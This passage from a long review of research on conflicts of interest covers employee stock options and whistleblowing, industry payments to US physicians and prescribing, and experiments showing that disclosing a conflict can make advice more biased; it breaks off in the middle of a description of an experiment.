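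Employees also act on what they know by leaving. *Information dispersion across employees and stock returns (2020)* used career histories from public companies to show that ordinary employees' moves into and out of a company predict its later share returns. If the employees who see trouble tend to leave, those who remain will think better of the company on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. A survey of current staff would then find optimism that resulted from these departures.

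### Stock options and whistleblowing

A dishonest company's share price can stay high for years. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether employees with more to gain from a high share price are less likely to report that their company's accounts are false. They studied 784 lawsuits that shareholders brought against 663 companies for alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and measured the stock options each company gave ordinary staff. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises.

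Posner (2016) gives the main figures in a summary on a law firm's website:

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Not accused of misreporting | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| Accused, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Accused, with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
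| Accused, with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |

The last two rows also refer to the period of misreporting. Both figures are below the overall average of 2.49 percent, so they must come from a somewhat different set of cases. Even so, the companies where no employee spoke up had 78 percent more options than those where one did. Call and colleagues argue that managers have a reason to use options to discourage whistleblowing, and that their findings are consistent with this.

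They also acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, because they could not observe why employees did or did not report. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan agrees and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects. Other features of the companies could explain the pattern. According to a Columbia Business School announcement in Athens CEO (2016), companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay staff in shares, and such a culture might silence people by itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) summarises a later study whose results suggest that financial reports are scrutinised more closely where ordinary staff receive a lot of equity. Outsiders watching closely may find a problem before any employee reports it.

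Even if options do cause employees to stay silent, their silence doesn't show that they approve. An employee who says nothing may know that the accounts are false and want to protect the value of their options, or may know and be afraid of losing their job, whether or not they hold options. They may never have looked at the accounts, or they may have looked and decided that nothing was wrong. They sincerely approve of what the company did only in the last case, and Call and colleagues' data look the same in all four.

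In their 2010 slides, Babenko and Sen report that staff bought fewer of their employer's shares at companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Some of those employees may have had doubts that they acted on privately. But there were only 46 corrections, and the result was no longer significant at the usual threshold once Babenko and Sen controlled for industry and other differences between the companies. Staff might also have bought fewer shares because business was bad, without suspecting anything about the accounts.

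Owning shares could also encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that shareholders gain in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows. It also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that shares people are free to sell make whistleblowing less likely. Both points could hold if the effect depends on when the employee can sell. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $50,000 while the fraud is hidden, but would be worth $20,000 if it were exposed now. If she can sell before the truth comes out, she gains $30,000 by staying silent. If she has to hold the shares until afterwards, and the delay makes the fraud so much worse that they end up worth $10,000, she loses $10,000 by staying silent.

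That calculation applies to an employee who knows about the fraud. Bénabou and Tirole predict that people have the most reason to deceive themselves about assets they cannot sell, so making staff hold their shares for years may strengthen their wish not to recognise a fraud, as well as their reason to report one they do recognise. Call and colleagues' comparison cannot show which effect is larger.

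### Anonymous reviews and later misconduct

Posting an anonymous review of an employer on a website like Glassdoor is much less risky than reporting the employer to a regulator. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, tested whether Glassdoor reviews contain early signs of misconduct. They identified words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law or other rules than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They then combined the counts of those words into a risk score and tested it on cases they had not used to build it.

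The score helped predict violations even after Campbell and Shang accounted for a company's size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. It rose before violations and fell while authorities were taking action. It was most useful for predicting misconduct further in the future, especially at companies with little history of it, where outsiders have the least information. In the published version, *Tone at the bottom (2022)*, the wording of reviews also predicted misconduct better than employees' star ratings alone, and it was associated with later whistleblower complaints.

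Employees' ratings of their companies also contain some information. Zhou and Makridis, in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that these ratings help predict financial misconduct beyond what the usual financial data show. Employees who were more likely to have inside information lowered their ratings while the misconduct was under way. *Do Employees Have Useful Information About Firms' ESG Practices (2024)* analysed 10.4 million anonymous reviews and found that they predict misconduct better than using only outside ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct.

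All of these employees had a stake in their company, if only through their wages, yet as a group they gave useful warnings. The studies do not compare reviewers who own shares with those who don't, so they cannot show whether ownership makes people less candid. They also do not show that reviewers knew about any wrongdoing. Campbell and Shang note that employees mostly write about everyday matters such as bonuses, promotions and pressure from their bosses. A salesperson who complains about impossible targets can accurately describe a cause of fraud and still believe the company is honest.

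## Industry payments to physicians

A physician who accepts lunch from a drug company has far less at stake than a banker or an employee with share options. The food often costs less than $15, and the physician earns nothing extra by prescribing the company's drug. If payments this small change medical decisions, even minor conflicts of interest matter. The United States is a good place to study this because companies there must publicly report what they give each physician, and a federal insurance programme records what many physicians prescribe.

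### The Open Payments database

Open Payments is a public database run by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older Americans. Makers and distributors of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to physicians, other clinicians such as nurse practitioners, and teaching hospitals, according to CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026). Companies submit each year's payments early the next year, recipients have 45 days to check them, and CMS publishes them by the end of June. Meals, gifts, travel and speaking fees count as general payments. Research payments are listed separately, as are shares that physicians or their families own in the companies. CMS says that a listing does not imply an improper relationship, and the programme does not prohibit any payment.

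CMS's figures for 2025 cover 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026) calls this the highest annual total so far, up from about $13.2 billion in 2024. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) breaks it down into $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion in general payments and $1.25 billion in ownership. The records name 667,898 physicians. Companies can leave out very small items, which CMS's *Data Collection* defines for 2026 as those under $13.82, unless the same person receives more than $138.13 over the year.

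Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* reports that 67 percent of American physicians received industry payments between 2015 and 2017. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, calculate that payments above $1,000 made up only 3 percent of payments from 2014 to 2016 but nearly 80 percent of their total value. Publishing the payments may itself change prescribing slightly. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* found that the generic share of prescriptions by nurse practitioners and similar clinicians rose by 0.23 percentage points, relative to physicians, after the reporting rules began to cover them.

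Researchers connect payments with prescriptions by matching the names and addresses in Open Payments to the records of Medicare Part D, Medicare's prescription drug program. Payment records also list the drug the company was promoting, so researchers can test, for example, whether physicians who accepted a lunch from a company selling a cholesterol drug prescribe that drug more than its competitors.

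### Free meals and brand-name drugs

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) examined industry payments and prescribing for the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes. The study covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments related to those drugs. Ninety-five percent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

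Physicians who had received a single meal prescribed the promoted drug more than those who had received none, and physicians who had received several meals prescribed it more still. The table gives DeJong and colleagues' results for one meal, and the figures that Time reported for physicians who had meals on four or more days:

| Promoted drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio after one meal | Prescribing after meals on four or more days, compared with none |
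|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 1.8 times |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.4 times |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 4.5 times |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 3.4 times |

The odds here are the number of prescriptions for the promoted drug divided by the number for its competitors. An odds ratio of 2.18 means that these odds were 2.18 times as high among physicians who had one meal as among those who had none. The absolute difference was small because physicians rarely chose desvenlafaxine. If those without a meal chose it 0.6 percent of the time, those with one meal chose it about 1.3 percent of the time, or 7 more prescriptions per 1,000. For rosuvastatin, the smaller odds ratio of 1.18 corresponds to a larger increase, from 8.8 to about 10.2 percent, or 14 more per 1,000.

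DeJong and colleagues describe their finding as an association, not cause and effect. The main difficulty in showing cause is that companies choose whom to visit. A sales representative has good reason to take lunch to a physician who already likes the drug, and to return more often if that physician keeps prescribing it. Such visits would produce both the difference in prescribing after one meal and the steady rise with further meals, even if the food and the sales talk had no influence.

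The dates make it harder to rule out that physicians already preferred the promoted drugs. The meals took place between August and December 2013, but the prescriptions covered all of 2013, so many must have been written before the meal that might explain them. Earlier meals missing from the database could have influenced those prescriptions, but so could an existing preference.

### Thirty-six studies with similar results

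The association between industry payments and prescribing is very well replicated. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 30 of the studies, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the paying company's drug, more prescribing of branded drugs or higher costs. The other six studies had both positive and null results, and 89 of the 101 analyses were positive overall.

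Mitchell and colleagues judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and they warn that researchers may have left null results unpublished. They still think the evidence points to a causal effect, because 25 studies found that physicians who received more in payments prescribed more, and nine found that the prescribing came after the payments.

The nine studies of timing are the better evidence. If companies everywhere seek out enthusiastic prescribers, every comparison of paid and unpaid physicians, or of heavily and lightly paid ones, will find a positive association between payment and prescribing. More such comparisons would make the association more certain without clarifying its cause.

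### Following the same physicians over time

Agha and Zeltzer compared each physician's prescribing with that physician's own earlier prescribing, which controls for any lasting difference between physicians who accept payments and those who don't. They studied Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, three blood thinners that were then new and expensive. Companies spent $103 million on payments to promote them between 2014 and 2016. Most of the payments were for food, with a median value of $13. Only about 0.3 percent of physicians were paid to speak or consult about a given drug, but they received an average of $38,261 over the three years.

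Agha and Zeltzer found that physicians were already increasing their prescriptions of a drug before their first payment. Suppose a physician prescribes it to 10, 11 and 12 patients in three successive quarters, then accepts a lunch and prescribes it to 14 the next quarter. The trend alone would have brought the number to 13, so the lunch accounts for at most one extra patient, not the three we would get by comparing 14 with the earlier average of 11. They allowed for such trends and still found that prescribing grew faster after payments began.

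The table shows how much each quarter with a payment added to the number of patients in their sample:

| What happened in the quarter | Average patients per quarter | Added patients | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician was paid to speak or consult | 5.94 | 0.37 | 6% |
| Physician received food | 1.11 | 0.06 | 5% |
| A colleague was paid to speak or consult | 1.12 | 0.02 | 1.8% |

These effects build up. Physicians who accepted food from a company did so in an average of four of the twelve quarters, which would add about 0.24 patients per quarter by the end, or a fifth of their average. Agha and Zeltzer note that Carey, Lieber and Miller, using a similar design, found that each payment raised prescribing by about 4 percent. Medicare records for cancer drugs that physicians administer themselves show an increase of the same size over the year after a payment. The increase began sharply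 in the month of the payment and faded within a year, a pattern that slowly growing enthusiasm would not easily explain.

An effect of 4 or 5 percent is much smaller than most of the differences DeJong and colleagues found after a single meal. The comparison is rough because the drugs and methods differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between paid and unpaid physicians reflects whom companies choose to visit.

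The design still cannot rule out that a representative heard a physician was about to take on many heart patients and visited just before the prescriptions would have risen anyway. Agha and Zeltzer therefore focused on the paid physicians' colleagues, defined as those who treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients within a year. The company had not chosen these colleagues, but they also prescribed more of the drug after the payment. The increase was larger among those who shared more patients with the paid physician (0.028 extra patients per quarter, compared with 0.008 among those who shared fewer). It hardly changed when Agha and Zeltzer controlled for everything happening in the same region, such as local advertising or a medical conference.

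Each colleague's response was small, but a paid speaker or consultant had more than 60 colleagues on average, so together the colleagues added more prescriptions than the paid physician did. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments of all kinds raised spending on the new blood thinners from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, and that about a quarter of the increase came through colleagues.

### Hospital limits on sales visits

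Another way around the problem is to study what happens when someone other than the physician or the company restricts the visits. Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted "detailing", the industry's term for sales visits to physicians. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 physicians at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar physicians whom no such policy covered, using records of 16.1 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

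Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. Its share then fell by 1.67 percentage points more at the hospitals with restrictions than among the comparison physicians, a difference equal to nearly 9 percent of its earlier share. The share of the average unpromoted drug rose by 0.84 points.

Strict policies seemed to work better. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that limited gifts, restricted salespeople's access to the building and enforced the rules, but at only one of the eight other hospitals. The strictest policies included penalties for physicians as well as salespeople, according to *Prescribing patterns change following direct marketing restrictions* (2017), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health.

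The hospitals introduced their policies at different times, so a single national event, such as one drug losing its patent, cannot easily explain the results. But the hospitals chose their own policies. A hospital that decides to keep salespeople out may also encourage its physicians to prescribe cheaper drugs, and that alone could have reduced the share of prescriptions for promoted drugs.

Together with the studies that follow individual physicians, this evidence makes it likely that contact with drug companies changes prescribing, but it does not show that the gifts are responsible. A typical food payment is for lunch that a representative brings to a physician's office while promoting a new drug, and the hospitals restricted the food and the promotion together. The measured effect of a small meal therefore includes any effect of the sales pitch. Separating the two would require randomly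 assigning physicians to visits with or without lunch, which no one has yet done.

### Whether patients gain or lose

Drug companies say that these visits inform physicians. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Doctors' Pharma Industry Ties and Medicare Prescribing* notes that payments might lead physicians to prescribe drugs that are unnecessary, less suitable or needlessly expensive, but that contact with companies might also teach them about better treatments. Healthcare Brew quotes the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, as saying that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence. Some critics of the payments partly agree. In an editorial on Larkin and colleagues' study, described in Psychiatric News (2017), DeJong and Adams Dudley welcomed the possible savings for patients but warned of the risks of cutting off the industry's teaching about new drugs without replacing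 it.

If visits mainly educate physicians, they should improve decisions about which patients to treat. Agha and Zeltzer tested this with patients who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent some of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, so better-informed physicians should prescribe them less often to patients at high risk of bleeding. After receiving food payments, physicians prescribed blood thinners to 1.7 percent more patients at high risk of bleeding and 1.7 percent more at low risk. Agha and Zeltzer also found no sign that payments brought prescribing closer to a guideline on which patients benefit most.

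Still, some of the extra patients treated probably benefited. Agha and Zeltzer cite work by Abaluck and colleagues in which only about half of the patients who met treatment guidelines were receiving a blood thinner. The new drugs were also more convenient than warfarin, the older alternative, because they did not require regular blood tests, though they cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of warfarin. The payments seem to have increased treatment both for patients who needed it and for patients whom it exposed to bleeding for little benefit.

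Medicare records show higher spending on cancer drugs after physicians received industry payments, but no improvement in patients' survival. Paid physicians also began treating patients who were already less likely to die and who may have had less to gain. Few other studies have looked at patients' health. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review covering studies up to July 2016, found 19 that met its standards. Fifteen of them consistently linked promotion to outcomes such as more inappropriate prescribing, lower prescribing quality or higher costs, but none measured patients' health.

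Accurate information can also mislead. A physician who hears a representative's accurate account of one drug's advantages, and never hears about its competitors, may overrate the drug. That opinion would be sincere but biased, and the bias would come from the one-sided evidence the company paid to deliver rather than from the physician's own stake.

### What prescriptions reveal about belief

Medicare Part D records show which drug a physician prescribed, but not why. Some physicians may have become convinced that the promoted drug is better. Others may think the drugs are equally good and write down the name they heard most recently. A physician with a speaking contract may know that a cheaper drug would do just as well and prescribe the expensive one to keep the contract.

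Deliberate corruption is an unlikely explanation for the effect of meals, because few physicians would knowingly give a patient a worse drug for a $13 lunch. Agha and Zeltzer reason similarly and suggest that the visits inform or persuade physicians, or make them feel they should return a favour.

Food payments for one of the new blood thinners also slightly increased prescriptions of its rivals. Someone repaying a favour has no reason to prescribe a competitor's product, so the payments probably led some physicians to think better of the new drugs in general, or at least to have them more in mind. Payments for speaking and consulting, however, reduced prescriptions of rival drugs. The reduction for each rival was about a third as large as the increase for the promoted drug.

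That pattern would fit physicians who want to keep a valuable contract, or who sincerely believe in the drug they speak about. The contracts give physicians a role as well as money. Like the debaters who came to believe the side they had been assigned, a physician who gives talks in favour of a drug might have changed his or her mind without any fee. The payment records cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the role, because everyone in this data who speaks for the company is paid.

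The colleagues had no speaking contracts to protect, and primary care physicians, who almost never receive such contracts, responded as strongly as cardiologists. Agha and Zeltzer suggest that when family doctors see patients return from a specialist with a new drug, they conclude that the specialist thinks well of it. If so, a specialist's biased judgment can spread to people who have no conflict of interest and hold it in good faith. But much of the response may not have involved the family doctor's judgment. Only 8 to 10 percent of the effect of payments came from patients who had not taken a blood thinner in the previous year, and the rest includes family doctors who renewed a specialist's prescription without forming a view of the drug.

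*How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, published in January 2026, found that a substantial minority of cancer specialists took payments from every company competing within a class of drugs they often prescribed. If payments worked only by creating loyalty to the company that paid, their effects should largely cancel out in these cases. The study found some evidence that physicians with such balanced payments still prescribed differently from others, but it calls for more research before anyone relies on this finding.

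Studies rarely measure physicians' beliefs directly; only one of the 19 in the systematic review of research up to 2016 did. Researchers could easily use an accuracy incentive, because clinical trials provide known answers. They could ask paid and unpaid physicians how much a drug lowered the risk of stroke in a published trial, and reward those whose answers were close. A gap between the groups would be good evidence that their beliefs differed, but not of what caused the difference.

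### Physicians' views of their own immunity

Surveys show that physicians tend to consider themselves hard to influence. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee confidentially surveyed 105 residents (trainee physicians) at one university programme. Most thought the majority of the promotions they were asked about were appropriate. Slightly over 60 percent said that contact with the industry did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed other physicians were equally unaffected.

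These answers do not strictly contradict each other. If four in ten residents are influenced, the other six can truthfully say that they are not and that other physicians are. But the residents had little basis for knowing which group they were in. The forensic experts and Moore and colleagues' agents were similarly slow to see bias in themselves. A physician who reports feeling uninfluenced is probably being honest, but the feeling is poor evidence that the physician is unbiased.

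Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2010) tested how physicians come to feel comfortable with gifts. They randomly assigned 301 residents to three versions of a questionnaire. According to MDedge, the questions about gifts were hidden in what looked like a survey of the residents' values and quality of life. One group answered the gift questions straight away. Another first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made to become physicians. The third answered the same questions about sacrifices and also read a suggestion that such hardships might justify accepting gifts.

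| Version of the survey | Residents | Found gifts acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about gifts first | 60 | 21.7% |
| Reminder of sacrifices first | 120 | 47.5% |
| Reminder and suggested justification | 121 | 60.3% |

The reminder more than doubled acceptance of gifts. The further rise from 47.5 to 60.3 percent is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly 5 percent of the time. Most residents who read the suggested justification said they disagreed with it, yet their group was the most accepting of gifts. This fits Kunda's view that people justify convenient conclusions without noticing.

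Because Sah and Loewenstein used random assignment, their experiment is better evidence of causation than any of the prescribing studies, but it supports a narrower claim. They varied the excuse for accepting gifts, not the gifts themselves, and they measured a moral opinion. A resident can decide that a free lunch is fair compensation for years of hard training without misjudging any drug. The excuse might still affect prescribing later, because someone who sees nothing wrong with a gift has little reason to check whether it influenced a prescription.

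### Company funding of drug trials

Physicians who accept no meals from companies still depend on clinical trials, many of which companies fund. Research payments are the largest category in Open Payments by value, but *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* points out that researchers have studied them much less than meals and fees.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the main summary of the evidence on whether funding affects results. It was published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, and it combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-funded studies reported favourable results 27 percent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. The flaws that reviewers usually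 check for in trials did not explain the difference, and company-funded trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and physicians from knowing who receives which treatment.

Trials can favour the company that pays for them even if no investigator misjudges the evidence. A company can test its drug against a placebo or a low dose of a competing drug, which makes a good result more likely. It can fund trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which is sensible and not in itself misleading. It can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs ten trials and five turn out well. If it publishes those five but only two of the others, 71 percent of the published trials are favourable, compared with 50 percent of all ten, even though every published report is accurate.

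Biased judgment is more likely to enter when investigators interpret their results. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies. Choices about design and publication cannot easily explain this difference, because the results and conclusions appear in the same paper. The investigators may have sincerely read too much into their data, or they may have written what the company wanted, and in some cases company staff may have done the writing. To find out, researchers could randomly assign investigators to receive company funding or not, give them all the same unpublished results, and ask each of them privately how well the drug works.

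## Experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

Open Payments works by disclosure, which means telling the recipient of a judgment or advice that its author has a conflict of interest. Jamal, Marshall and Tan note in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* (2016) that corporate governance reforms and rules on auditor independence also assume that disclosure reduces bias in professional judgment. Disclosure is cheap, and it lets people keep the income that creates the conflict. But it protects recipients only if they know how much to discount the advice and advisers do not respond by giving worse advice. Experiments since 2005 have found problems with both conditions.

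### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in detail. The participants were 147 students, divided into advisers and listeners. The listeners had to guess the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Each listener received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed. Listeners earned up to $5 for a guess close to the true value.

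In one group, advisers earned more when the listener guessed accurately, so they had no conflict of interest. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the listener guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Listeners in one of these two groups did not know how the adviser was paid. In the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told them. After writing their suggestions, all advisers gave a private estimate of the jar's value and earned up to $2 if it was accurate.

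The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table shows the average results:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
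| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Listeners' guesses were about $2.50 further from the suggestions than when the conflict was hidden, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). Disclosure significantly increased listeners' errors. Listeners also earned about a fifth less and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of significance.

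These results are harder to interpret because people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. Someone who sensibly discounted a suspicious suggestion could therefore end up further from the right answer. Listeners who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, which was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were often far too high or far too low.

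### Worse advice without a clear change in belief

The advisers' private estimates are better evidence of their beliefs than their suggestions are, but receive much less attention. The private estimates did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .18). Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4 but the average private estimate by only 16 cents. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested about $7 more than they privately thought the jar was worth. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure led to worse advice, but not that it changed what advisers believed.

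There is slightly more reason to think that the stake itself affected belief. The two groups with a conflict, combined, privately valued the jars about $1.25 higher than the group without one. The published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 80 cents, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to nearly $3. Cain suggests that some advisers may have partly persuaded themselves, which would have eased their guilt. But they gave their private estimates just after writing an inflated figure, which could have pulled the estimates upwards even if they had no wish to believe it.

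### House prices and repeated contact

A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided the problem of underestimated jars. It appears in Cain's thesis and is one of four studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Listeners guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh from a photograph, a map and details such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Advisers also saw each house's tax valuation and what similar homes nearby had sold for.

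Each listener kept the same adviser for all four houses. Before each of the last two houses, everyone learned the sale price of the previous one, so listeners could notice if their adviser had exaggerated. Advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write by hand that they earned more if the listener's estimate was high.

The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Disclosure made no difference when advisers had no conflict, so the table gives only the undisclosed version of that group:

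| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Listener's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Listener's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000. Listeners discounted the advice significantly more, but only by about $14,000. Compared with listeners who weren't told of the conflict, they guessed somewhat but not significantly higher and earned over a third less. Learning the sale prices did not noticeably help them, but two rounds of feedback may have been too few.

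The house-price advisers knew they were exaggerating. Those with a disclosed conflict suggested prices over $50,000 higher than their own private estimates, which were almost the same as those of advisers with no conflict. By contrast, Moore and colleagues' agents privately favoured their clients even when paid a fixed fee. The advisers had money at stake but no client to represent. They also had good information about the houses, which may have left them little room for self-deception, so the comparison is only weak evidence that representing a client affects belief more than money does.

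In 2019 Sunita Sah published a direct replication of the house-price experiment by Cain and colleagues. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. When she combined her results with the original ones, however, listeners earned less when advisers disclosed. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive the advice.

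### Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse advice. One is strategic exaggeration, which means giving more extreme advice because one expects the listener to discount it. Suppose a listener's own first guess is g, and the listener gives the advice a weight w between 0 and 1. The final guess is then

w·a + (1 − w)·g,

where a is the advice. An adviser who wants the listener to end up at a target T has to suggest

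a = g + (T − g)/w.

Suppose the listener's first guess is $14 and the adviser wants the final guess to be $18. If the listener trusts the adviser and gives the advice a weight of w = 0.8, the adviser has to say $19. If disclosure lowers w to 0.4, the adviser has to say $24.

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment had a reason to aim for a target guess, because their pay stopped rising once the guess was more than $5 too high. In other settings, it is less obvious why disclosure would make advisers exaggerate more. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that an adviser who could gain by exaggerating more, and felt no restraint, should have done so before the disclosure.

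The other explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the listener has been warned. An adviser might hold back out of concern for the listener while the conflict is hidden, but once it is disclosed, the adviser may feel that the listener is responsible for being careful. This can happen even if the adviser doesn't expect the listener to discount the advice.

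Both explanations predict the results of the coin and house experiments, so Cain and colleagues tested each in a separate study. The test of strategic exaggeration had mixed results, according to Loewenstein and colleagues. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected listeners to ignore an obviously inflated figure. In the other study, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first.

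Loewenstein and colleagues consider this strong evidence for moral licensing. It shows that people hold the moral view that licensing requires, but not that this view made advisers exaggerate. In a more direct test, researchers would tell advisers that their listener has read the disclosure but must adopt the adviser's figure. Advisers would then have no discounting to offset, so any extra exaggeration would point to licensing.

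Psychologists also use the term "moral licensing" more broadly, for people who behave well and then feel free to behave badly. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of that broader effect, links it to being observed by others, which may explain why many online studies failed to replicate it. The evidence that good behavior also makes people judge their own later bad behavior less harshly is inconclusive. These findings bear only indirectly on disclosure, but advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict because they expect less blame from others rather than because they feel less guilt.

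### Why listeners follow advice they distrust

Listeners may discount advice too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to make them answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or received only a vague warning. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

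The one remedy Cain and colleagues found was to show listeners biased advice together with unbiased advice. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only when listeners received both at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Few patients or investors get advice under those conditions.

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much as roll B on average, and about 92 percent of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers got a die roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Among choosers whose conflicted adviser recommended B, 52 percent followed the advice when the conflict was hidden and 81 percent did when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who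 knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two reasons. Turning down the advice after a disclosure can look like an accusation of corruption, which people find uncomfortable (insinuation anxiety). People may also feel obliged to help an adviser who has openly told them what he or she stands to gain, as they might when a beggar asks them directly (the panhandler effect). *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four further experiments, three with medical scenarios and one in the field with real money. Disclosure lowered trust in the advice but could also make people worry that rejecting it would signal distrust.

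Choosers were much less likely to follow the bad advice when an outside source told them about the conflict and the adviser didn't know they had been told. They also resisted it more when they could decide in private or had time to think. A patient who reads at home about a physician's payments should therefore feel less pressure than one who hears about them in the consulting room.

Some people may trust an adviser more after a disclosure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes how a disclosure can suggest expertise, since a company is more likely to hire a physician who knows the field well. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) studied disclosures on blogs, where the rest of the page can draw readers' attention away from even a short, clear statement.

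When the advice is good, a loss of trust can do harm. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, call the effect of disclosure on relationships where the advice is good a blind spot. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. Some also heard the doctor say that he would profit from it. Those who heard this trusted him less and were less willing to consult him again, although the advice was identical and they had no way of knowing whether it was bad.

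### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest, but many real advisers can, for example by declining a company's gifts. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested how having this choice changes the effect of disclosure. Listeners saw only a small corner of a large grid and had to guess how many of its dots were filled, while their advisers saw the whole grid and knew the exact number.

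When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again. They overstated the number by 29 dots on average when the conflict was hidden and by 92 when it was disclosed. In two further experiments, advisers could instead choose to earn $5 if the listener guessed correctly, or accept a conflict that paid $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high. A guess counted as correct if it was within 10 dots of the true number, 455:

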